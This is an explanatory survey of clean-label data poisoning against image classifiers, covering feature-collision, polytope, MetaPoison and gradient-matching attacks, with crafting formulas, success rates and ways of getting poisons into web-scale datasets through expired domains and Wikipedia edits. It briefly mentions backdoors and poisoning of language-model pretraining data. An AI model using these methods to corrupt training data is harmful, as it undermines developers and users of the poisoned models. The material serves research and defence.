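# Clean-label poisoning: why corrupted training examples that look normal are hard to detect

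## What is a clean-label poisoning attack?

In clean-label poisoning, an attacker slightly alters a few training examples but leaves their labels correct, so that a machine learning model trained on them makes an error the attacker chose. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. In a typical case, the attacker changes the pixels of one photograph of a dog so slightly that viewers still see a dog. The photograph enters the training set labeled "dog", and the trained model then classifies one particular photograph of a fish as a dog. The attacker does not alter the fish photograph, and the model classifies other images about as well as it would have without the attack.

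### Classifiers, features and training

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" and "fish". Its makers train it on labeled examples instead of writing rules for telling the classes apart. They collect a training set, say 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish, each labeled with its class, and adjust the program's internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) until its answers match the labels. They then measure its accuracy on test images that were not used in training.

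The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks, which pass a picture through a stack of layers. The last layer before the output produces a list of numbers, which is the picture's position in feature space. In Inception v3, a widely used image network, the list has 2,048 entries. Photographs of two dogs on different backgrounds may differ in almost every pixel and still lie close together in feature space, so the output layer only has to draw a boundary between dogs and fish. Two pictures that look identical to a person can also lie far apart in feature space, and clean-label attacks depend on this.

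A developer with only 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish would normally use transfer learning. They would download Inception v3, a network already trained on the large ImageNet photograph collection, keep its feature layers fixed, and train only the last layer. A looser version briefly retrains all the layers. From-scratch training starts every layer from random weights. For example, a network might be trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, including frogs and airplanes. An attacker can compute in advance where a picture will land in feature space if the feature layers are fixed and public, but in from-scratch training that space does not exist yet when the attacker prepares the poisons (the altered training examples).

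### Where clean-label attacks fit among poisoning attacks

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by whether the attacker alters only the label, only the input, or both. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division and separately sorts attacks by aim, so the two divisions form a grid. The attacker may want to reduce accuracy overall, cause an error on a chosen target image, or create a backdoor, which causes an error on any input that carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

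| What the attacker alters | General loss of accuracy | Error on one target image | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Wrong labels on many ordinary images | The target image itself, added under a wrong label | Wrong labels on selected ordinary images |
| Input only (clean-label) | Small changes to many training images | Poisons that pull the target image into their own class | Altered images that already belong to the target class |
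| Both (dirty-label) | Invented images with arbitrary labels | Possible, but a wrong label alone is enough | Images of other classes, given the trigger and relabelled as the target class |

A general loss of accuracy is the easiest aim to notice because it usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025). The other two aims make clean-label poisons hard to detect because they leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. An attack on a single unaltered target image is called a triggerless attack, as opposed to a backdoor attack.

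Keeping the labels correct makes poisoning harder. An attacker who controls the labels can simply insert the target image several times under the wrong label, which, according to NIST, is why researchers study single-target poisoning mostly in its clean-label form. Backdoor attacks also typically need more poisoned examples when the labels stay correct. But clean-label poisons pass any check that compares each image with its label.

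### What the attacker and the defender can do

A threat model states what each side knows and controls. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, give a compact one. The training set holds *n* labelled images, and the attacker replaces *m* of them, where *m* is far smaller than *n*. Each poison starts from an ordinary image, the base image, and keeps its label:

x_poison = x_base + δ, with |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value, and y_poison = y_base

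Here *x* is an image, *y* is its label, and δ is the alteration. Some attacks overwrite a small patch of the base image instead of spreading a faint change across it.

The attacker cannot control the labels because someone else assigns them. NIST calls this a realistic assumption and gives malware detection as an example. Attackers can upload files to a threat-intelligence platform, but the files are labeled using antivirus signatures or other external methods. The attacker also cannot alter the training code. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, treats outsourced training as a separate and much more exposed setting, because an untrusted company runs the whole process and returns a model.

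In a triggerless attack, the attacker also cannot alter the target image. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot rewrite the competitor's message, but can send mail to people whose inboxes are used to train the filter. A backdoor attacker needs more access, since someone has to add the trigger to the input when the model is in use.

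Attack success rates mean little without knowing what the attacker is assumed to know, and these assumptions vary widely. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it. The attacker in Shafahi and colleagues falls between the two, knowing the network and its weights but not the training data. This is plausible for transfer learning, where the pretrained network is often a public download. An attacker who doesn't know the network can train a substitute, craft poisons against it and hope they also work on the real one.

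The defender has much less information. Han and colleagues describe a defender who receives the mixed dataset without knowing how many poisons it contains, which images they are, what the target is, how large the alterations are or which method produced them. Test accuracy does not reveal the attack. Discarding most of the data would defeat nearly any attack but produce a poor model, so a fair test of a defence has to count the clean images it discards as well as the attacks it stops.

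Three quantities recur in the experiments:

- The **attack success rate** is the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wants. For a triggerless attack, researchers repeat the whole procedure with many target images and count the successes. For a backdoor attack, they add the trigger to test images from other classes and count how many the model assigns to the target class.
- The **poison budget** is the number or share of training examples that the attacker alters. It ranges from a single image to 500 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, which is 1%.
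- The **perturbation bound**, ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A bound of 2, which Shafahi and colleagues used in one experiment, is invisible to the eye.

### How poisons enter a dataset from outside

An attacker can poison a training set without breaking into the developer's systems. Developers gather pictures from the web automatically, so the attacker can post altered images and wait for a crawler to collect them. The plan depends on luck, because the attacker does not know which pages the crawler will visit.

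Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found a way for an attacker to avoid relying on luck. Because of cost, privacy and copyright, the publishers of many very large image datasets distribute a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. Some of the domains on the list have since expired, and anyone can buy them. The new owner can then serve a different image at the old address to everyone who downloads the dataset from then on.

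The team calculated what this would cost for ten datasets. Control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images, would have cost no more than $60 a year in 2023. That share is roughly 40,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M. COYO-700M was exposed even when it was new. It had taken nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that were for sale for under $1,000 in total.

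Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloads these lists, returning only error messages. They counted more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own machines by replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and training a model that matches pictures with text. The model misclassified the chosen image as intended in 60% of cases, though this percentage is rough because it comes from one trained model and ten object classes.

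The study demonstrates a way to get altered pictures into training data more than it demonstrates clean-label poisoning. An attacker who buys a domain controls the picture but not the caption, just as a clean-label attacker does not control the labels. But the new picture need not fit the old caption, and the authors note that attacks on collections nobody inspects do not have to be stealthy. Clean-label poisons become worthwhile when a person or a filter checks that pictures and labels agree.

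The standard remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the image file changes. Six of the datasets now publish such hashes, and the most popular download tool can check them. LAION (2024), the non-profit behind the LAION collections, confirms that it computed image hashes in March 2023 because of the study. That December, it withdrew the larger LAION-5B because the dataset contained links to suspected child abuse imagery, and it carried the hashes over to the replacement, Re-LAION-5B. However, three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the study came without hashes.

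Checking hashes also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Most of the others still online had presumably just been resized or re-encoded. A matching hash also shows only that an image is the same one the publisher indexed, so an image that was already poisoned when the crawler first collected it would pass the check.

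Text datasets are open to similar attacks. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who edited each article just before it was copied could get malicious text into 6.5% of the English articles, leaving aside countermeasures such as bans. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive used for training language models, and detected comment sections on 3.4% of them. It concludes that attackers could feasibly use public comments, but not automated advertisements, to get text into training data.

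Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had done this to two image datasets. They looked for domains that had changed hands and begun serving different pictures, and found no sign of an attack. NIST does list real poisoning incidents, including mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter and doctored ransomware samples submitted to the malware service VirusTotal. Those incidents targeted systems that kept learning from whatever users sent them.

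### The first attacks

Attacks using harmful but correctly labeled data existed before the term "clean-label poisoning". Around 2008, researchers showed that training a spam filter on spam stuffed with ordinary words could make it classify legitimate mail as spam, even though the training messages were correctly labeled. Researchers first poisoned an accurate neural network with correctly labeled data in 2017, using changes too small to see.

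Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, were mainly looking for a way to trace a model's prediction back to the training examples responsible for it. An influence function estimates how a small change to one training example would alter the model's error on one test example, without retraining the model for every possible change. For a training example *z* with input *x*, and a test example *z_test*, the quantity is

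I = −∇_θ L(z_test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇_x ∇_θ L(z)

where *L* is the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and θ stands for the weights. Read from the right, the formula tracks how a change in the pixels alters the pull of *z* on the weights, how far the weights then move, and what that movement does to the error on the test image. The matrix *H*, made of second derivatives of the average training loss, captures how firmly the rest of the data holds the weights in place.

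An attacker can use the same formula to find which way to change each pixel to increase the test error. Koh and Liang changed every pixel slightly that way, brought the image back within the permitted limits, retrained the model, and repeated this 100 times. They used Inception v3, training only its last layer, on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. By altering one training image, chosen separately for each test image, they flipped 335 of those 591 predictions, or 57%. Altering two training images flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

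The conditions of this demonstration favored the attacker. The attacker needed the complete training set, which was small, and the authors expected the attack to get harder with more data. They also kept each altered image within the same 8-bit representation as the original. On that description, saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round the changes away. The most useful images to alter were ambiguous ones the model was already unsure about, such as a photograph containing both a dog and a fish.

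Koh and Liang found that the poisons moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about as much as that average distance in feature space. They remarked that a defender might therefore catch the poisons by looking in feature space.

Shafahi and colleagues named the attack a year later and showed that the attacker doesn't need access to the training data. Their method, feature collision, searches for an image that resembles the base image in its pixels and the target image in its features. On the same dog-and-fish task, one poison image per trial was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials, while average test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. They caution against expecting a perfect success rate elsewhere, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801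 training examples, so it could fit every image, including the poison.

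## How can a correctly labelled image change the verdict on another image?

The last layer of a classifier receives only an image's position in feature space, not its pixels, so it gives two images at the same position the same label, whatever they look like. In a feature collision attack, the attacker makes an image that people label "dog" but that has almost the same position as a particular photograph of a fish. Training then adjusts the last layer until it outputs "dog" at that position, so it also labels the fish photograph "dog".

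### Crafting the poison

To make such a picture, Shafahi and colleagues search for the image x that minimizes

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target image (the fish), b is the base image (the dog), f is the part of the network that turns pixels into features, and the double bars measure distance. The first term shrinks as the poison approaches the fish in feature space. The second shrinks as the poison's pixels approach the dog's, and this similarity is why a reviewer will still label it "dog". β sets the balance between the two terms. The search could return the fish photograph itself if β were zero, and would return the original dog photograph if β were very large.

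The search starts from the dog image and alternates between two steps. The first slightly changes every pixel in the direction that most reduces the feature distance, and the second mixes in a little of the original dog to pull the pixels back. Neither step uses the training set. In the dog-and-fish experiment, the search ran for at most 1,000 rounds and stopped early if the poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space, the smallest distance between any two training images. The attack also succeeded every time when a cap of 2 out of 255 on the change to each pixel value replaced the second step.

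### Why faint changes can move features far

An image has thousands of pixel values, and many tiny changes add up if they all push a feature in the same direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial examples this way. These are images that an attacker alters slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values in all, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of these values, with some weights equal to 1/√3072, or about 0.018, and the rest equal to −1/√3072. The attacker may change each color value by 8/255, or about 0.031.

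- If the attacker picks the direction of each change at random, most of the effects cancel. The feature typically moves by √3072 × 0.018 × 0.031, or about 0.03.
- If the attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one, nothing cancels. The feature moves by 3072 × 0.018 × 0.031, or about 1.74.

The aligned change is 55 times as effective, though it alters each pixel value by the same amount. This advantage grows with the square root of the number of values. For a picture of 299 × 299 pixels, the size that Inception v3 normally takes, the aligned change is about 518 times as effective. This fits Shafahi and colleagues' observation that higher-resolution base images needed fewer rounds of search.

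Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits while adding random noise to the images, but it still misclassified at least 86% of digits with aligned changes. When they trained on aligned changes instead, that error rate fell to 17.9%.

The calculation is a simplification, because real features are not plain weighted sums and a collision has to match 2,048 of them at once. Researchers also dispute whether the linear account fully explains adversarial examples. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers resisted them. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds another cause. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and one small change can strengthen some while weakening others. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*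 (2026) reports that networks trained to resist such changes drop the fragile features, which leaves less overlap. Whichever explanation is right, the attacker can use the network's gradient to find which way to change each pixel.

### How the boundary takes the target along

Because the poison lies next to the fish, a clean model would classify the poison as a fish too. The attack works only after training corrects this apparent mistake.

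Suppose a network had only two features, x and y (here x no longer stands for an image). Dogs cluster around (−2, 0) and fish around (2, 0), and the clean boundary between them is the vertical line x = 0. The target is an unusual fish at (1, 3). The attacker adds a poison at (1, 2.9) labelled "dog". The clean boundary misclassifies the poison, so training has to move the boundary, and the diagonal line x = y is one that fits.

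| Point | Position | Answer with x = 0 | Answer with x = y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the dogs | (−2, 0) | Dog | Dog |
| Centre of the fish | (2, 0) | Fish | Fish |
| Poison, labeled "dog" | (1, 2.9) | Fish | Dog |
| Target, a real fish | (1, 3) | Fish | Dog |

Both class centres stay on the correct side of the boundary, although each is now 1.4 units from it instead of 2, so most ordinary images keep their class. The line 10x + y = 12.95, for example, would separate the poison from the target and classify both centres correctly. But a line that separates the two images has to pass through a gap of 0.1, and nothing in training moves the boundary there, because the target is not a training image and misclassifying it does not add to the training loss.

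In Shafahi and colleagues' dog-and-fish experiment, a single poisoned image turned the boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first of 100 passes through the training data. This made the model misclassify the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Test accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points in any trial.

The perfect score depended on the last layer having more weights than there were training images. Each image sets a condition that the weights should satisfy, and when there are more weights than conditions, some choice of weights satisfies them all as long as no image appears twice. With far more images than weights, there might be no such choice, and the weights with the lowest total error could be ones that misclassify the one odd dog. The target would then still be classified as a fish.

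Adding classes does not necessarily protect the developer, because each class also adds weights. Adding a class of 900 cat images gave the layer 6,144 weights for about 2,700 images, and all 100 attempted attacks succeeded.

### Retraining every layer

A developer who retrains all the layers also changes the feature space, which can make a single poison fail. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a small version of AlexNet, an early image network. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and then retrained it briefly with one poison added, a frog image whose features nearly matched those of a chosen airplane. After retraining, the frog was back with the other frogs in feature space, while the airplane remained in its own class and the boundary had hardly moved. The poison had reached the airplane's position by exploiting flaws in the network's early layers, and retraining on the correctly labelled frog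 repaired those flaws.

To stop the network from separating the two images again, the authors laid a faint copy of the target over each base image before starting the search:

new base = 0.3 × target + 0.7 × base

The frog picture then contains some of the airplane, so repairing the early layers does not remove it. The attack also used 50 poisons, each made from a different frog. To resist it, the network would have to find features that separate the airplane from all 50 while keeping it among the other airplanes. When the attack succeeded, the network instead moved the airplane into the region of the frogs. The boundary again barely moved, unlike in the two-feature example, where it moves past a stationary target.

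With 50 poisons, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. The success rate was 53% for randomly chosen airplanes and poison frogs, and 70% for the 50 airplanes that the clean network was least sure about. In a test on one target, the attack failed without the overlay, without the search for a collision, or when all the poisons were made from the same frog. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes another method, in which poisons push the target across the boundary during retraining without colliding with it first.

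The overlay makes the changes to the poison images easier to see. A 30% overlay changes a pixel by more than 8 out of 255 wherever the two pictures differ by more than about 27. *Poison Frogs!* reports that an overlay of this strength is often hard to notice, but concedes that some of the frogs do not look clean. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) is more critical and shows a cat that the method made unrecognizable.

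Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the result depends heavily on the setup. They repeated the attack with 50 poisons on the small AlexNet, choosing targets and classes at random, and it succeeded in 92 of 100 trials. They then changed one thing at a time:

- With ResNet-18, a more modern network, success fell to 4%.
- With a perturbation bound of 8, it fell to 7%.
- With the common practice of randomly cropping and flipping the training images, and a more usual training algorithm, it fell to 51%.

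The attack therefore achieved its high success rate on an old network and with changes large enough to see, so that rate is weak evidence of how well the attack would work against a developer who retrains a modern network.

### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also depends on the network, because a poison that sits on top of the target in one network's feature space may be far from it in another's. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) reduced this problem by placing several poisons around the target instead of one on top of it. Their attack is called convex polytope, after the shape whose corners are the poisons.

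In the two-feature example, the attacker could put one poison at (0, 2) and another at (2, 4). Each is 1.4 units from the target, 14 times as far away as the single poison was. But the target at (1, 3) lies halfway between them, so any straight boundary that puts both poisons on the dog side also puts the target there. The line that separated the single poison from the target now misclassifies the poison at (2, 4).

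Zhu and colleagues proved that if the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, every linear classifier that gives the poisons a certain label also gives it to the target. This is because the region a linear classifier assigns to a class contains every such average of its points. Otherwise, some linear classifier will give the label to all the poisons but not to the target. The guarantee covers only the last layer, and only if training fits all the poisons.

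An attacker who does not know the developer's network can craft the poisons on several substitute networks at once. For substitutes numbered i and poisons numbered j, the attack minimizes the sum over all substitutes of

‖fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

while keeping every pixel within the perturbation bound. The weights c may differ from one substitute to the next, so the target can sit in a different part of the shape in each network. Dividing by the size of the target's features stops any one network from dominating the sum. The authors also randomly switched off some of each substitute's neurons in every round, a technique known as dropout, to imitate a larger collection of networks.

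The experiment used five poison ships among 500 training images, 50 frogs as targets and 18 substitute networks. The attack was tested on eight developer networks. Six shared an architecture (a layout of layers) with one of the attacker's substitutes but had different weights, and two had an architecture that none of the substitutes used. When the developer trained only the last layer, feature collision succeeded at most half the time on any network, while convex polytope succeeded about half the time or more on most of them.

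The looser requirement also made the changes to the poison images harder to see. In one example, the target was a fish and the base images were pictures of hooks. Feature collision left a fish's tail visible in one hook picture and almost a whole fish in another, while convex polytope left no obvious pattern.

The attack was again less effective when all the layers were retrained, and success fell almost to zero if the poisons surrounded the target only in the last feature layer. Surrounding the target in several layers at once raised success above 60% on every architecture that the attacker had used as a substitute. Success remained very low on GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the substitutes.

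Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found a weakness in the method. Once the target is just inside the shape, the search has nothing left to improve, so the target tends to end up near the edge. A slightly different feature space can then leave it outside. Their solution was to fix all the weights at 1/k for k poisons, so that the search drives the average of the poisons onto the target:

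‖f(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ f(pⱼ)‖²

This puts the target at the centre. It also removes the slow search for the best weights, so 4,000 rounds took 47 minutes instead of 1,002. The best-tested variant, which averages three dropout samples per round and takes somewhat longer, beat convex polytope by 7.44 percentage points when the developer trained only the last layer and by 26.75 points when the developer retrained all the layers. In a test of whether centring was responsible, which used nine sets of fixed but unequal weights, success generally rose as the weights became more equal.

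Even so, many attacks failed. With a shorter search of 800 rounds, five poisons succeeded in 42.5% of cases and ten in 57.75%, averaged over eight networks. Attacks usually failed because the training set contained real frogs very close to the target, which kept the target classified as a frog. Adding more poisons helped by outnumbering those frogs. Allowing larger pixel changes raised the success rate only from 33%, at a perturbation bound of about 8, to around 40%, where it levelled off.

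The attacker in these tests also knew which images the developer's network was pretrained on. When the substitute networks were trained on none of those images, the success rate dropped to 20–25%, and bullseye polytope had hardly any advantage left.

### The attacks under equal conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the three attacks in the same setting. They gave the attacker one network and a perturbation bound of 8, and trained only the last layer on the poisoned data. They allowed 25 poisons among 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, and 250 poisons for Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and larger images. The table gives the share of 100 trials that succeeded. Where the attacker did not know the developer's network, the figure is an average over two networks.

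| Attack | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, unknown network | Tiny ImageNet, known network | Tiny ImageNet, unknown network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

A likely reason feature collision did so much worse on CIFAR-10 than on dogs and fish is that a single small picture cannot always reach the target's position within the bound, while the average of several poisons can. A lack of spare weights does not explain the difference, because ResNet-18 has 512 features, so with ten classes the last layer had 5,120 weights for 2,500 images.

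Han and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a network known to the attacker and no defence, feature collision succeeded in 15–35% of trials, depending on the perturbation bound, and bullseye polytope succeeded in 95–100%.

Success rates on unknown networks are low partly because the attacker crafted the poisons on a single network. When Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed 250 poisons on CIFAR-10, a tenth of the training images, feature collision succeeded 93% of the time on the known network but only 17% on unknown ones. Crafting the same number of poisons on several networks raised the success rate on unknown networks to 69%. Convex polytope reached only 37% under the same conditions, so its advantage over feature collision does not hold for every number of poisons. None of the three attacks was designed for networks trained from scratch, so researchers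 developed other methods for those, such as gradient matching.

All three attacks also target one exact image, which matters if the target is a physical object that will be photographed again. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target image after crafting the poisons, the success rate fell from 92% to 7% for feature collision and from 88% to 40% for convex polytope. Aghakhani and colleagues addressed this by aiming the poisons at the average position of several photographs of the same car, taken from different angles. Using five photographs instead of one, while keeping the number of poisons at five, raised the success rate on views the attacker had not used by more than 16 points, to about 50%.

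## Does the attack work when a network is trained from scratch?

Clean-label attacks can succeed against networks trained from scratch, but feature collision almost never does, because the attacker has no finished feature space in which to place the poisons. Collisions crafted on a substitute network help little because the developer's network starts from different weights, trains on the images in a different order and learns different features, partly from the poisons themselves. In a test with dogs as poisons and birds as targets, *MetaPoison* reports a 0% success rate for feature collision at every poison budget.

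### A problem inside a problem

The attacker therefore has to choose poisons for their effect on the finished weights. In symbols, the attacker looks for the poisons X_p that minimize

L_adv(x_t, y_adv; θ*(X_p)), where θ*(X_p) is the θ that minimizes L_train(X_c ∪ X_p, Y; θ)

Here x_t is the target image, y_adv is the wrong label the attacker wants it to receive, X_c is the clean training data, and Y holds the correct labels of all the training images. The attacker's loss, L_adv, is low when the network gives the target the label y_adv. The second half of the line is the developer's ordinary training. One minimization is nested inside the other, so testing one candidate set of poisons takes a full training run.

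In principle, the attacker could compute how each pixel affects the final weights by tracing the gradient back through every training step. *MetaPoison* calls the full problem intractable for deep networks, and in its setting the attacker would have to trace about 100,000 steps. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) has since traced the gradient through a complete but short CIFAR-10 training run of 12 passes through the data. By altering 1,000 of 40,000 training images, the method cut test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, while the strongest earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point. But this attack targeted overall accuracy and could change labels and pixels freely, so it does not show how much exact gradients would help a clean-label attacker.

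### Looking two steps ahead

*MetaPoison* replaces the full training run with its next two steps. Starting from a partly trained network with weights θ₀, the attacker computes

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L_train(θ₀)
θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L_train(θ₁)

where α is the step size and the training data include the poisons. The attacker then adjusts the poisons' pixels to reduce L_adv at θ₂. Two steps are rarely enough to change the target's label, and in one test the attacker's loss never fell far enough for that during crafting. The poisons only have to nudge the weights a little, because the developer's training will repeat the nudge thousands of times.

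The poisons have to work at any stage of training and from any random start. The attacker therefore averages the loss over 24 substitute networks, each at a different stage, and trains them a little further between updates to the poisons. A network that reaches the end of its training schedule starts again from new random weights. Poisons crafted on a single network were ineffective. The number of training steps the attacker looked ahead mattered less, since anything from two to nine worked about equally well.

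The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a perturbation bound of 8 and a slight shift in the colors. With 500 poisons, or 1% of the training set, the attack succeeded in 40–90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes. The success rate fell steeply as the poisoned share dropped from 1% to 0.1%, although even one altered dog image occasionally worked. The attack can also work when only some of the poisons reach the training set. A random 500 from a batch of 5,000 poisons did better than 500 crafted as a complete set. This helps an attacker who posts images online and cannot control which ones a crawler collects.

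The attack also worked on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a network on uploaded data without revealing the network's design. With 250 poisoned images among the 50,000, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time across 20 trained models and ten target birds. That rate is far below the laboratory figures, but the attacker knew nothing about the network or how the service trained it.

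### Matching the gradient

If the attacker could control labels, the simplest attack would be to add the target bird to the training set with the label "dog". At every step, that image would push the weights toward classifying the bird as a dog. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) use a method called gradient matching to craft correctly labeled dog images that push the weights in nearly the same direction.

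Let a be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the weights, and p the sum of the training gradients of all the poisons. The attacker changes the poisons' pixels, within the perturbation bound, to minimize

1 − (a · p) / (‖a‖ ‖p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the expression is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. It compares only their directions because their sizes vary greatly during training. Unlike feature collision, this comparison covers the weights of every layer.

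A first-order approximation shows why this helps the attacker. When the developer takes a training step of size α along the gradient g of the ordinary training loss, the attacker's loss changes as follows:

L_adv(θ − αg) ≈ L_adv(θ) − α (g · a)

The attacker's loss therefore falls whenever g · a is positive. Suppose a network has only two weights, a is (3, 4), and the clean images contribute a gradient of (1, −1). The dot product is 3 − 4 = −1, so a step with α = 0.1 raises the attacker's loss by about 0.1. If the poisons add a gradient of (0.3, 0.4), the dot product becomes −1 + 2.5 = 1.5, and the same step lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.15. The poisons' gradient has this effect even though it is only about a third as long as the clean one, because it points in the same direction as a.

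Geiping and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss falls at every step if the total training gradient stays aligned with a, the gradient of the attacker's loss, and the steps are small enough. The attacker can't guarantee this alignment, because they craft the poisons on one trained network with fixed weights, while the developer's weights change throughout training. The evidence that the alignment persists comes from an experiment in which the average alignment stayed positive throughout a poisoned training run but turned negative after the first phase of a clean one.

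Because the method uses one fixed network, the attacker can download a pretrained one and needs only the images to be altered, not the rest of the training set. On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons and a perturbation bound of 16, random cropping and flipping by the developer cut success from 100% to 32.5% when the attacker didn't account for it. When the attacker cropped and flipped the poisons in the same way while crafting them, success recovered to 91.25%.

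In a comparison on ResNet-18 with the same budget and bound, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and MetaPoison 42.5%. The feature-matching objectives used in bullseye polytope and feature collision succeeded only 3.75% and 1.25% of the time. But on a shallow six-layer network with a bound of 32, they succeeded 78.75% and 52.5% of the time, so feature matching can work from scratch if the network is simple and the changes are large.

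Geiping and colleagues were also the first to poison a modern network trained from scratch on the full ImageNet collection, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes. They altered 0.05% of the images with a perturbation bound of 8, and ResNet-18 misclassified eight of ten targets, with one network trained for each target. Crafting the poisons took less than four hours on graphics processors, compared with an estimated 500 days or more for MetaPoison. All the poisons come from the class that the target is meant to join, and an average ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the collection, so the attacker altered about half the images in that class. In CIFAR-10, a budget of 1% is a tenth of one class.

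Geiping and colleagues attacked Google's service with a budget of 0.1% and raised the bound to 32. They tested one target in five training runs. The wrong label was among the model's top five guesses in every run, but was its first guess in only one. Sleeper Agent, a later backdoor attack, also uses gradient matching.

### Success rates under a common protocol

All these figures come from experiments that the attack's designers set up themselves. Schwarzschild and colleagues fixed the conditions to compare attacks fairly. Their from-scratch test on CIFAR-10 allows 500 poisons and a perturbation bound of 8. A seeded random draw picks the targets and base images, so every attack faces the same 100 cases. The developer crops and flips the training images. The attacker has a ResNet-18, and the score is the average over a ResNet-18 and two other architectures. The Tiny ImageNet version allows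 250 poisons and runs 25 trials on a single architecture, which the attacker knows.

The table shows the benchmark results next to the success rates that Schwarzschild and colleagues got when they recreated the original experiments for four of the attacks.

| Attack | Original conditions, recreated | CIFAR-10 from scratch | Tiny ImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 1.33% | 4% |
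| Convex polytope | 88% | 0.67% | 0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 2.67% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | Not recreated | 2.33% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | Not recreated | 26% | 32% |

The fall from 69–92% to under 3% makes the attacks look more fragile than they are, because three of the four were designed for networks that are already trained. The fourth, the clean-label backdoor, was originally tested on a network trained from scratch, but that network was unusually narrow and the perturbation bound was twice as large. Under the common conditions, its success rate still fell from 86% to 1%. Bullseye polytope's 44% success rate on Tiny ImageNet is surprising for an attack that targets feature space. But with 25 trials, that is 11 successes against 8 for gradient matching, too small a difference to rank the two.

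Most of gradient matching's failures on CIFAR-10 occurred on architectures the attacker had not used to craft the poisons. In Geiping and colleagues' own run of the benchmark, poisons crafted on one ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on that architecture, 36% on the similar MobileNet-V2 and only 8% on VGG11. Crafting them on six networks, two of each architecture, raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35% and the average to about 41%.

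More recent studies report much higher success rates, largely because they test the attack only on the architecture the attacker knows. In 2026, Han and colleagues followed the benchmark's protocol with ResNet-18 alone and found that gradient matching succeeded in 75% of trials at a bound of 8, 95% at 16 and 100% at 22. They ran 20 trials per setting, so the 75% figure has a wide margin of error.

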